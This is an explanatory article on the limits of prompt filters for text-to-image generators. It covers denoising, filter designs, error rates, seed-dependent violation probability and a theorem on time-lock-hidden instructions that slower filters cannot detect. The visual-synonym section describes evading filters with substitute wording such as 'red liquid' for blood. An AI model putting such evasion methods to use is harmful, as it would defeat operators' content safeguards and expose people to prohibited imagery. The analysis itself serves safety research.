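# Why prompt filters cannot fully control what text-to-image diffusion models draw

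## How a prompt becomes a picture and where a filter can stand

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of the best-known ones, including Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by an encoding of the prompt. The companies that operate these models for the public have content policies, which typically prohibit sexual images of real people, extremist propaganda and some kinds of graphic violence. A violating image is one that the operator's policy prohibits.

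Operators can enforce such a policy at several points, the earliest of which is the prompt. A prompt filter is any check that decides from the text alone, before generation, whether a request may proceed. Checking a prompt takes far less computing than generating an image, and blocking a request prevents the violating image from being made. Because the filter checks only text, how much control it gives the operator over the images that the policy covers depends on how the model turns prompts into images.

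### From words to image

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages by which Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, turns a prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall" into a picture.

The first component, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at the start and another at the end, and pads the sequence to a fixed length. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then converts the tokens into a matrix of numbers called the embedding, with one row per token. The rows depend on one another, so the row for "bicycle" also reflects the "red" that came before it. The generator works from this matrix instead of the words the user typed.

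Next the program generates an array of random numbers, or noise, from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In Stable Diffusion this array is a compressed stand-in for the picture, known as a latent. A number called the seed determines this starting noise, so the program produces the same image again if the seed, model, prompt and settings are all the same.

Then the denoising begins. A neural network estimates which part of the array is noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats on the slightly cleaner array. One step looks like this:

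$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,(x_t - b_t\,e_t) + s_t\,n$$

Here $x_t$ is the array at step $t$, and the steps count down from $T$ (pure noise) to 0 (the clean result). The network's estimate of the noise is $e_t$, $b_t$ sets how much of that estimate to subtract, and $a_t$, slightly larger than 1, rescales what remains. Both $a_t$ and $b_t$ follow from a fixed schedule that assigns a noise level $\beta_t$ to every step. $a_t$ is $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$, and $b_t$ is $\beta_t$ divided by $\sqrt{1-m_t}$, where $m_t$ is the product of the values $1-\beta$ up to step $t$. The last term, $s_t\,n$, adds a small amount of fresh random noise, which some versions of the method leave out.

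The prompt enters through the noise estimate. At every step the network makes two estimates, $p_t$ with the embedding and $u_t$ without it. For the first, each region of the array draws on the rows of the embedding that bear on it most, a mechanism known as cross-attention. The program then combines the two into the $e_t$ that it uses for the step:

$$e_t = u_t + \eta\,(p_t - u_t)$$

This is called guidance, and its strength, $\eta$, is typically 7.5. Suppose the estimate at one position in the array is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it. Guidance multiplies the difference of 0.04 by 7.5 and adds the result, 0.30, to 0.20, which gives a combined estimate of 0.50. This exaggerates whatever differs between a picture made with the prompt and one made without it. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into a full-size image, and the user sees a red bicycle against a stone wall.

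No step in this sequence checks whether the picture contains a bicycle or what else it contains. The prompt influences each step, and the final picture depends on both that influence and the noise. Different seeds can therefore give different pictures that fit the prompt equally well. One might show a racing bicycle in bright sun, photographed from the side. Another might show an old bicycle with a basket, ivy on the wall and a person at the edge of the frame.

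OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how much images varied when the same prompt was repeated, as part of a study of demographic bias. OpenAI ran loosely worded prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times each and counted how many gave more than one result. With DALL·E 3 and prompts for a single person, apparent gender varied for 35% of the prompts and apparent race for 52%. The seed may not explain all of this variation, because ChatGPT rewrites a request before DALL·E 3 receives it and the wording could have differed between runs. Apparent gender stayed the same across all 20 runs for the other 65% of prompts, although they specified none. A new seed varies only what the model's training has left variable, and the prompt may leave much more open.

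Not every current generator is a pure diffusion model. In the same addendum, OpenAI described the image generator it launched in ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, in contrast to DALL·E. Autoregressive generators, as *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) explains, represent an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They produce these tokens one after another, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's generator may combine the two designs. Experiments from outside the company, reported in *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), suggest that a transformer first predicts visual tokens and a diffusion model then turns them into pixels.

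The difference between diffusion and autoregressive generators matters little for a prompt filter. An autoregressive generator has no starting noise, but it normally picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so chance enters throughout the sequence. In OpenAI's 20-run test, for example, the 2025 generator varied the apparent gender for 46% of single-person prompts and the apparent race for 85%, more than DALL·E 3 in both cases. Any text-guided generator combines the prompt with chance and with patterns learned in training to produce a picture, and a prompt filter checks the words before this happens.

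### What a prompt filter reads

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. An operator can see exactly why a prompt was blocked and can add a term in minutes. But because a blocklist only compares strings of characters, it ignores context. A list that includes "shot" because of gun violence also blocks "a portrait shot on old film", while a prompt that avoids every listed word passes, whatever it describes.

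A trained text classifier processes the whole sentence. Its developers train it on many prompts labeled with categories such as "sexual" or "harmless", and it learns to score new text for each category. The operator chooses the score above which a request fails. OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator are commercial examples. Such a classifier can distinguish the two senses of "shot" if its training examples included both. However, the image generator uses a different encoder with different training, so it can interpret the same phrase differently from the classifier.

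Some researchers close that gap by placing the check after the text encoder, so that it reads the embedding. Qi and colleagues built such a filter for Stable Diffusion. They found that the prompt's end marker gathers information from all the other tokens as it passes through the encoder, so its row in the matrix summarizes the whole request. A small three-layer network reads that row and classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is unsafe, the system looks for changes to its tokens that bring the embedding back into the safe range while keeping as much of the harmless meaning as possible, then draws the altered request rather than refusing. They also describe an earlier system, GuardT2I, in which a language model translates the embedding back into ordinary sentences that can be inspected.

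A check on the embedding has the advantage of examining what the generator will use. But it is trained for one encoder, so an operator who changes the encoder has to retrain it. It also runs before the first denoising step, and the embedding is the same for every seed, so the check cannot distinguish between the different images a prompt can produce.

The newest type of filter is a language model that applies a written policy. It can weigh purpose and setting, which many policies require. For example, OpenAI's rules for its 2025 generator generally allowed violence in fictional or artistic contexts and hateful symbols in critical or educational ones, and no word list can express that distinction. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) reports that the company trained a reasoning model to work directly from safety specifications written by people, and that the model also helped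 staff find ambiguities in the policies. The chat assistant can also act as this type of filter by declining to call the image generator.

Strictly, a check that also examines an uploaded photograph or the finished picture is more than a prompt filter, even if one language model does it all. The distinction matters because operators now often use one model at several points in the process.

### The other places to intervene

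The prompt is one of seven points at which an operator can act. The points run in order from the model's training to its use.

| Point | What the operator does there | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted images before the model learns from them | OpenAI filtered graphic sexual and violent images out of DALL·E 3's training set |
| Model weights | Edits the trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept | Erased Stable Diffusion, a research method |
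| Prompt | Accepts or refuses the request on its text | Language-model policy checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
| Prompt rewriting | Changes the wording before the generator receives it | ChatGPT removed public figures' names from prompts for DALL·E 3 |
| Sampling | Steers the denoising away from unwanted content | DALL·E 3's second attempt after a sexual image |
| Finished image | Inspects the picture and withholds it if necessary | The output monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
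| Account | Reviews a user's activity over time and suspends the account | OpenAI's suspensions for repeated misuse |

Which of these an operator can use depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can use all seven. A developer who publishes the weights can use only the first two, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the checks outside it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released, according to Qi and colleagues, with no safety measures built into the model, and its developers filtered the training data of a later version.

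OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early example of a full stack of safeguards. A user sent a request to ChatGPT, which could refuse it. The Moderation API, a text classifier, checked the messages, and blocklists covered a range of categories. ChatGPT then rewrote the request as a longer, more detailed prompt. The rewriting improved the pictures and also helped enforce policy by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects generically and giving people specific attributes where the user had given none.

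Rewriting the user's prompt leaves two prompts to filter. The original shows what the user wanted, but the generator draws from the rewritten text. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change the meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. An operator who filters only the original prompt misses anything the rewriting added.

DALL·E 3 had output classifiers, models that checked the finished image and could block it from reaching the user. One of them detected what OpenAI called racy content, meaning nudity or sexual material. When it detected such an image, the system sent the same prompt back to the generator with a special flag, and the classifier then steered the denoising away from that type of image during sampling. This changed the picture without changing the prompt, which a text filter could not do.

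OpenAI explained in the card why it had not relied on input filtering. Testers had found visual synonyms, which are acceptable words that lead the model to draw what a prohibited word would have produced. OpenAI took these as evidence of a weakness in input classifiers and of the need for several layers of safeguards.

Three years later the stack has fewer named parts, and language models do more of the checking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, of September 2026, first describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful material in the training data. Before a request reaches the image model, language models check it against the policy and refuse it if it fails. The card for the preceding version, Images 2.0, listed "safety classifiers" at this step. Another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then reads all the text and any uploaded images together, and examines the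 finished picture before the user sees it. The 2.5 card mentions neither a blocklist nor rewriting prompts for policy reasons, though the product may still use both.

The card also describes safeguards that apply beyond a single request. OpenAI monitors use after the fact. For biological risks, it combines automated review of conversations with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. In 2025, OpenAI was already banning users whose uploads matched known images of child sexual abuse.

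Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI replaced much of the filtering that runs before image generation, and the newer checks can use context that the older ones could not. It continued to check finished images throughout. Dropping that final check would have saved computing on every image, so keeping it suggests that better prompt checks had not made it redundant.

### Measuring a filter's mistakes

A check can fail by letting a violating case through or by blocking a harmless one. Recall is the share of violating cases the check catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks.

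Suppose a filter receives ten requests, each for one image. Five would produce violating images and five harmless ones. The filter blocks four of the violating requests and two of the harmless ones. Its recall is four out of five, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is two out of five, or 40%. One violating image reaches a user, and two people with harmless requests get nothing.

Recall and false-positive rate have to be read together, because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100% and one that blocks nothing has a false-positive rate of zero. Most classifiers give a score, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking. A stricter threshold generally raises both rates, but a better classifier can improve one without harming the other. The first version of DALL·E 3's racy-image classifier had a recall of 88.9% and a false-positive rate of 22.3% on one of OpenAI's test sets.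 After OpenAI tuned the classifier and corrected and extended its training images, recall was almost unchanged at 88.1%, and the false-positive rate fell by more than half, to 10.4%.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a popular service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If nearly all of those are harmless, a check with a 1% false-positive rate would block about 40 million acceptable images every week.

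Published figures seldom isolate the prompt filter. For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce violating images through the entire stack. With the Sunburst version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the stack blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a violating image that a user would have seen. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a violating image, the stack's recall was about 95%. That figure combines the checks on text with the check on the finished picture, so the text checks could account for most of it or rather little. The test also included no harmless requests, so it cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

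Prompt filters are also harder to evaluate than the ten requests above suggest. Each request could be labelled violating or harmless because it stood for one finished image, but a prompt can produce different images under different seeds. If the bicycle prompt gave a violating picture under one seed in a thousand, an evaluator would have to decide whether to count the prompt as violating before measuring any filter's recall on it.

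## The argument that words do not settle the picture

The argument that prompt filters cannot fully control a generator starts from prompts that can give both violating and harmless pictures. It has four premises:

1. The content policy prohibits depictions, so whether an image violates it depends on what the image shows.
2. The prompt, the model and the seed together determine the image.
3. A prompt filter reads only the prompt.
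4. Many prompts lead to violating images under some seeds and harmless images under others.

If all four are true, every rule that decides from the prompt alone will pass some violating images or block some harmless ones.

The second and third premises only describe how generators and filters work. The first needs a qualification, since an operator may also prohibit certain requests regardless of the picture that would result. For those rules, the text is the right thing to check. The fourth premise is a claim about how real models behave, and most of the argument depends on it. If each prompt produced violating images either always or never, a sufficiently accurate filter could sort the prompts without error.

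### Violation probability and the lowest possible error

A prompt's violation probability, $q$, is the share of its images that violate the policy, over all seeds on one model. Nobody can run every seed, so researchers estimate $q$ from a sample. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates $K$ images from a prompt and divides the number that a classifier marks as unsafe by $K$. It also counts the prompts that gave at least one unsafe image. The two measures can differ widely, because the chance of at least one violating image in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^K$. If $q = 0.1$, for example, four attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one violating image.

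Suppose an operator knew $q$ exactly for every prompt. If the filter allows a request for one image, that image violates the policy with probability $q$, and allowing it was a mistake. If the filter blocks the request, the image would have been harmless with probability $1-q$, and blocking was the mistake. The better choice is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$. Choosing at random does not help. A filter that blocks the prompt with probability $r$ is wrong with probability

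$$r(1-q) + (1-r)q,$$

which always lies between the other two values. The lowest error rate that any prompt-only filter can reach is therefore the average over all requests:

$$E_{\min} = \sum_i w_i \,\min(q_i,\, 1-q_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of requests that use prompt $i$. Statisticians call this kind of limit the Bayes error. It is zero only if every prompt in use has a $q$ of 0 or 1. A prompt with $q = 0.5$ adds the most, since no rule does better on it than a coin toss.

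The formula treats a missed violating image and a blocked harmless one as equally bad, though few operators would. If a miss is $c$ times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block every prompt whose $q$ is above $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 19$, the threshold is 0.05. A higher $c$ means fewer misses and more wrongful blocks, but the total number of mistakes cannot fall below the minimum the formula gives.

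In an invented example, a service receives 1,000 prompts, each for one image. Of these, 900 have a 0.001 probability of producing a violating image, 80 have a probability of 0.1 and 20 have a probability of 0.8. The expected number of violating images is 0.9 + 8 + 16, or 24.9. The operator knows these probabilities and can choose how many groups to block, starting with the riskiest.

| Prompts blocked | Violating images prevented | Harmless images lost | Violating images shown | Total mistakes |
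|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| The 20 with q = 0.8 | 16 | 4 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Those and the 80 with q = 0.1 | 24 | 76 | 0.9 | 76.9 |
| All 1,000 | 24.9 | 975.1 | 0 | 975.1 |

Blocking only the riskiest 20 prompts gives the fewest mistakes, 12.9 in 1,000, which is the minimum from the formula. It prevents four violating images for each harmless one lost. Blocking the middle group as well prevents eight more violating images but loses 72 more harmless ones, nine for each violating image prevented. The last 0.9 violating images are spread over 900 prompts that are almost always harmless. The filter can prevent them only by blocking everything, losing 999 more harmless images for each violating one prevented. A better classifier would not change these numbers, because the operator in the example already knows every $q$.

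### How often prompts fall in between

How much this matters in practice depends on how many real prompts have intermediate values of $q$. In the studies that follow, "unsafe" refers to the researchers' own categories, not to any company's policy.

Repeating a prompt with different seeds is the most direct way to test whether the prompt alone determines if an image is unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026), a study of training data, did this with a model trained only on images that its safety classifier had not marked as unsafe. The model generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, which came from a test set in which nine out of ten prompts were meant to elicit unsafe content. 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image, 2% gave one every time, and 40% gave unsafe images under some seeds only. Across all the images, 15.6% were unsafe, so the prompts with mixed results must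 have given an unsafe image about one time in three.

Sixteen images are too few to reveal a small $q$. A prompt with $q = 0.01$ gives 16 safe images in a row 85% of the time, so some of the 57% probably belong with the mixed prompts. False alarms by the classifier have the opposite effect, because a single one makes an always-safe prompt look mixed. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of images from the models in the study were classified as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues attributed to classifier noise. False alarms at that rate could explain roughly 10 of the 40 percentage points, but not why the mixed prompts gave so many unsafe images.

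In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) found even more variation with prompts from real users. They used ten seeds for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a public collection of prompts chosen for their association with inappropriate images. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, classified 32.3% of the images as unsafe, but 82.8% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. If every prompt were always safe or always unsafe, these two figures would be the same.

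Let $m$ be the share of mixed prompts, which gave both safe and unsafe images within ten attempts, and $a$ the share that gave only unsafe ones. Together they make up the prompts that gave at least one unsafe image, so $a + m$ is 0.828. Each mixed prompt gave at least one unsafe image in ten, so $a + 0.1m$ is at most 0.323, the overall share of unsafe images. Subtracting gives $0.9m \geq 0.505$, so at least 56% of the prompts were mixed. Allowing or blocking a mixed prompt misjudges at least one of its ten images, so even the best prompt-only rule would misjudge at least 5.6% of all the images. The true minimum is probably higher, since 5.6% assumes that every mixed prompt gave exactly one unsafe image.

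Automated labels are a weakness of both studies. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used human raters instead. They took captions from news photographs and had a language model rewrite them as explicit requests for five kinds of harmful content. They generated images from both versions with five open models whose external filters they had switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, and each image received at least four ratings. The percentages below count every image that the raters placed at "mild" or above for the relevant type of content.

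| Content | Images from prompts requesting it | Lowest model | Highest model | Images from ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 74% | 98% | 0.4% |
| Sexual | 47.6% | 32% | 66% | 0.8% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 28% | 70% | 2.0% |
| Stereotypes | 43.6% | 34% | 66% | 3.2% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 4% | 60% | 0% |

Even explicit requests for sexual content failed to produce it more than half the time, and ordinary captions occasionally produced unsafe images. The eight raters agreed closely on sexual content, gore and self-harm, but less on stereotypes and hate speech. The figures for those last two categories are less certain because of this and because all the raters had a Greek cultural background. The small percentages for ordinary captions also rest on very few pictures, since 0.4% of 250 images is one image.

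The same prompt can also have a different $q$ under another company's rules. Raters called 9.2% of the images from explicit sexual prompts only mildly sexual, so a policy that allowed mild content would lower the rate from 47.6% to 38.4%.

The CERTH figures are averages over many prompts, so 47.6% alone does not rule out that about half the prompts always gave sexual images and the rest never did. The experiments with repeated seeds make that unlikely, and the human ratings suggest that classifier errors do not fully explain the variation.

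### Labels from text and labels from pictures

A filter that judges only whether the wording is acceptable does worse than the minimum, because unacceptable wording and violating images often occur without each other. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a dataset of 195,000 captions, each paired with an image generated from it. They had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts, generated the images with models that had no content restrictions, and labelled the captions and images separately.

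The caption and image were both unsafe in 52.3% of the pairs and both safe in 8.8%. In 30.5% an unsafe caption led to a safe image, and in 8.4% a safe caption led to an unsafe one. Poppi and colleagues cite a caption about fraud that produces an ordinary office scene and a harmless caption about an operating room that produces disturbing surgical images. A filter that blocked exactly the captions labelled unsafe would catch 86% of the unsafe images in this dataset but also block 78% of the safe ones.

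These percentages would be very different on a public service, where most people ask for harmless things. Some of the mismatches are labelling errors. When people checked 1,000 pairs, they agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels. Still, the dataset shows why a test that takes its labels from the prompts can make a text filter look better than it is.

OpenAI had the same problem when it built the racy-image classifier for DALL·E 3. The company first labelled its training images by running a text moderation tool on the prompts, assuming that a prompt marked unsafe would have produced an unsafe image. Many of the images from prompts marked unsafe were safe, and the wrong labels made the classifier less accurate.

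To correct the labels, OpenAI ran the images through a Microsoft service that scores how racy a picture looks. Staff checked 1,024 images by hand to choose a cut-off score, which the company used to relabel the training set. On images from DALL·E 3's early trial, relabelling raised the classifier's AUC from 73.9 to 81.1. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a classifier gives a randomly chosen racy image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100. The classifier's design stayed the same, so the gain came from replacing labels based on words with labels based on pictures. The mismatch was therefore large enough to affect the classifier's performance, but the experiment gives no estimate of $q$ because OpenAI did not report how many labels it changed.

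### Objections

A filter's developers could generate images from many prompts, measure how often each prompt gives a violating image, and train the filter to predict $q$ for new prompts instead of judging their wording. This would improve on filters that learn from text labels, but it could not bring the error below the minimum, which already assumes perfect knowledge of $q$.

Estimating $q$ also takes many images when $q$ is small. If 3,000 images from one prompt contain no violation, an operator can be about 95% confident that $q$ is below 0.001. A trained filter can use evidence from similar prompts, so it needs fewer images for each, but it has to be retrained when the image model changes because $q$ can change too. For a 2026 report, *InGuard*, a group at the Chinese company Alibaba ran one set of prompts through five recent open models and had a vision-language model check the images.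 For the same sexual prompts, the share of violating images ranged from 30.5% to 76.9% depending on the model.

Another reply is that the operator could block more prompts. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that some mistakes of one kind or the other will remain, and it may well be the right choice for the worst content. In the invented example, an operator who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a wrongful block should refuse all 100 of the riskier prompts, which prevents 96% of the violating images but also 8% of the harmless ones. But heavy blocking cannot eliminate violating images unless ordinary prompts have a $q$ of exactly zero, and the evidence suggests that some do not. In the CERTH study, plain news captions produced a few images that raters considered harmful, and in *InGuard* the rate varied by kind of harmless prompt, up to 3.2%. How much harmless work an operator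 loses also depends on how rare violating requests are.

One objection is that the filter could run the generator itself and look at the result. If it uses different seeds from the one used for the user's image, the test runs yield only an estimate of $q$, and the minimum error still applies. If it uses the same seed, it produces the exact image that the user would receive. The filter is then checking a finished image instead of a prompt, so it can be as accurate as any other image check, but it also takes as much computing.

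Several research groups have tried to reduce computation by checking partway through generation. Liu and colleagues built a classifier, Wukong, that examines the generator's internal state after 10 denoising steps out of a typical 50, when the array still looks like noise to a person. On their own dataset, it classified 94.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the best text-only filter. On I2P, the figures were 85.8% and 74.9%. The text filters' errors come from both poor estimates of $q$ and variation between seeds, and the experiment does not separate the two. *InGuard* includes a similar check about halfway through generation, which saves at least half of the denoising steps on the requests it stops.

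*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) uses guidance, the step that exaggerates the prompt's effect on the noise estimate. Simple linear classifiers could identify unsafe generations early from this signal, and stopping them then cut generation time by more than 60% on each of five generators. All of these methods run after the starting noise has entered the calculation, so they can use information about the particular image that the prompt does not contain. They weaken the economic case for prompt filters but do not change the argument about prompt-only rules.

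An operator could also remove the randomness by always using the same seed for the same prompt. Each prompt would then produce exactly one image, so every $q$ would be 0 or 1 and the minimum error would be zero. Users would have to reword a request to get a second version of a picture. More importantly, a perfect filter would exist in principle, but it would have to predict the generator's result for every possible prompt without repeating the generator's computation. The obstacle would then be limited computing power rather than missing information.

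### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a result about this second obstacle for language models that answer in text and filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. The assumption about speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be checked.

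The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts cause the model to give harmful answers, and they take about as long to write as the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its author can set quickly but that anyone else needs a fixed amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The version that Ball and colleagues use goes back to Rivest and colleagues in 1996. The author multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

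$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing by $n$. A solver who does not know the primes has to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times, each time starting from the previous result. The author can use the primes to shorten the exponent first.

With $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The author knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent $2^{10}$, or 1,024, with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10, and calculate $2^4 = 16$ at once. Anyone can factor 77, but no known method on ordinary computers can factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time. Cryptographers widely assume that a solver cannot speed up the squarings, but nobody has proved it.

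In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to the puzzle as the key, and hides the result in text that reads like an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter with less time cannot detect that an instruction is there.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in this proof to recover and obey hidden instructions, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore shows that prompt filtering fails for at least one possible model, but not that it fails for any model now in use. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. This is a reason to treat the result as a warning, though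 it gives little indication of how likely such a failure is.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a limit in existing language models. They tested the models with several kinds of filter and gradually allowed each filter more queries. In every case, the rate of harmful answers fell at first and then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful answers mainly by keywords, so harmless answers containing those words may account for part of the remaining rate.

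Neither result applies directly to image generators. The theorem needs a model that can carry out a long calculation chosen by the attacker and then act on the answer. A diffusion model runs a fixed series of denoising steps, and nobody has shown that one could do such a calculation. In the theorem, a filter with enough time could also find the harm hidden in the prompt, but no filter could tell from the bicycle prompt which seed will come up. By analogy, though, a filter that does much less computing than the generator may miss what the generator will draw, even when the prompt alone determines it. The analogy is closest for services in which a language model rewrites the request before the image model receives it, because the theorem is about that kind of model.

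Ball and colleagues also proved a corresponding result for filters that check a model's output. It applies where harm is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Nudity or gore in a picture is usually far easier to recognise, so the result is less of a problem for filters that check finished images for such content.

### Partial control

A prompt filter can still be useful even though it cannot fully control a generator. In the invented example, refusing 20 of 1,000 prompts prevented 64% of the violating images and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Few other safeguards could do as much before the model generates anything.

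The studies that show intermediate values of $q$ also show how informative the prompt is. In the CERTH study, requests for gore produced it 89.2% of the time, and ordinary captions produced it 0.4% of the time. In *InGuard*, the rate for risky prompts ranged from 21.6% to 94.0%, depending on the model and the type of content, while the rate for every kind of harmless prompt was at most 3.2%. A filter can use differences this large even though it cannot predict any single image. It works best when most requests have a $q$ close to 0 or 1, and worst on requests in the middle, where allowing and blocking are both often wrong.

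An operator can handle those without a yes-or-no decision by sorting prompts into three grades, as the *InGuard* system does. It refuses unsafe prompts, leaves benign ones alone, and adjusts the embedding of the risky ones in between to make a violating image less likely. Every request that reaches the generator also goes through the check partway through denoising. In the group's tests on five models, this combination gave a safe outcome for 97.9% to 98.8% of the prompts. It did as well as or better than a conventional pair of filters on the prompt and the finished image, and it interfered with far fewer harmless requests.

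## Visual synonyms: different words, the same picture

A filter can distinguish requests for gore from ordinary captions fairly well when the requests mention gore. A visual synonym avoids that mention by using acceptable wording that has the same visual result as a prohibited word. OpenAI's example, from its testing of DALL·E 3, is "red liquid" in place of "blood". A personal essay on image generators, *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, gives ketchup as another substitute. Both are acceptable as text, but either can produce a picture that seems to show blood.

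Visual synonyms differ from misspellings and euphemisms, which keep the meaning of the prohibited word. An operator can correct a misspelling before the filter runs, and a text classifier can learn from examples that "passed away" means "died". "Red liquid" does not mean "blood" and could not replace it in a hospital's appeal for donors, but the two are interchangeable in a picture.

OpenAI also distinguished visual synonyms from innocent prompts that produce inappropriate images. For example, an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew something suggestive when given a description of a picnic. The two cases differ in what the user wants, which may not be clear from the prompt. A set designer who wants a pool of red liquid and someone who wants gore can type the same sentence.

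### Likeness in meaning and likeness in appearance

A text classifier learns from sentences, so it treats phrases as similar if people use them in similar ways. "Red paint" appears in sentences about brushes and hardware shops, while "blood" appears in sentences about wounds and veins. An image generator learns from pictures and their captions. It has to produce a glossy red patch for either phrase, and nothing in its training forces the two patches to look different.

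Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turned this into a two-part definition. They compare three prompts: an explicit one ("a bloody crime"), a visual synonym ("spilled red paint") and a harmless control ("spilled blue paint"). The cosine similarity of two encodings measures how closely these lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. If $E(s)$, $E(b)$ and $E(x)$ are the encodings of the synonym, the control and the explicit prompt, the first condition is

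$$\cos(E(s), E(b)) - \cos(E(s), E(x)) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a positive margin. With invented similarities of 0.9 to the control and 0.3 to the explicit prompt, the difference is 0.6, which satisfies a margin of 0.5. The second condition concerns the pictures. The synonym's image must differ from the control's and move towards the explicit prompt's.

Both conditions can hold at once because changing one word can greatly alter a picture while barely altering what the sentence is about. Swapping "blue" for "red" in a prompt about a puddle, for example, leaves the subject of the sentence almost the same, but colour is most of what makes a puddle look like blood in the image.

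To find out when the resemblance appears, Huang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's internal state at each denoising step with its state for a reference prompt that described a bloody scene. They scaled the results so that harmless prompts scored 0 and explicit ones scored 1. Visual synonyms began close to 0, then rose sharply towards 1 midway through denoising.

Much of this change ran through a small share of the network's attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention mechanism. About a tenth of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the importance that a statistical model assigned when separating unsafe prompts from harmless ones. For violence, Huang and colleagues collected the 100 strongest responses from the five most important heads, and 96 of them came from unsafe generations, compared with 19 for five heads picked at random. A prompt filter runs before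 the heads respond, so it has to predict the resemblance from the words.

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) and *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) both found that in current systems, including commercial ones, a check on the wording can still conflict with what the picture shows.

### Why a longer blocklist does not help

Adding "red liquid" to the blocklist would also block prompts for paint, tomato juice, cough syrup and pasta sauce, which are presumably what most people who use the phrase want. Suppose that 10,000 prompts a day contain the phrase and 50 of them lead to gore. Blocking it would prevent 50 violating images and 9,950 harmless ones, or 199 harmless images for each violating one. A list of phrases also doesn't account for the rest of the scene, which affects whether a viewer sees a red patch as juice or blood.

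The list would also have to be very long. Ten words for the colour, ten for the substance and ten for the way it lies on the floor already make 1,000 phrases for one puddle, in one language. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to list every visual synonym, because users can keep inventing new ones.

The test set in *InGuard* treats five cartoon characters as protected, including the blue robot cat Doraemon. It also includes prompts for figures that only resemble one of the five, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", and counts these as acceptable. These prompts are among the harmless ones for which at most 3.2% of the images were risky, so a filter that blocked every description resembling a protected character would have been wrong about them at least 96% of the time.

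A better filter has to block visual synonyms but still allow harmless requests that produce similar pictures. Huang and colleagues collected difficult examples of these harmless requests, including chopping tomatoes, which puts a knife and a lot of red in the same picture.

### Filters that use the generator's own encoding

Filters such as SafeGuider, which classify a prompt using the generator's own encoding of it, are the best defense against visual synonyms that prompt filtering offers. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images, so its encodings partly reflect how things look.

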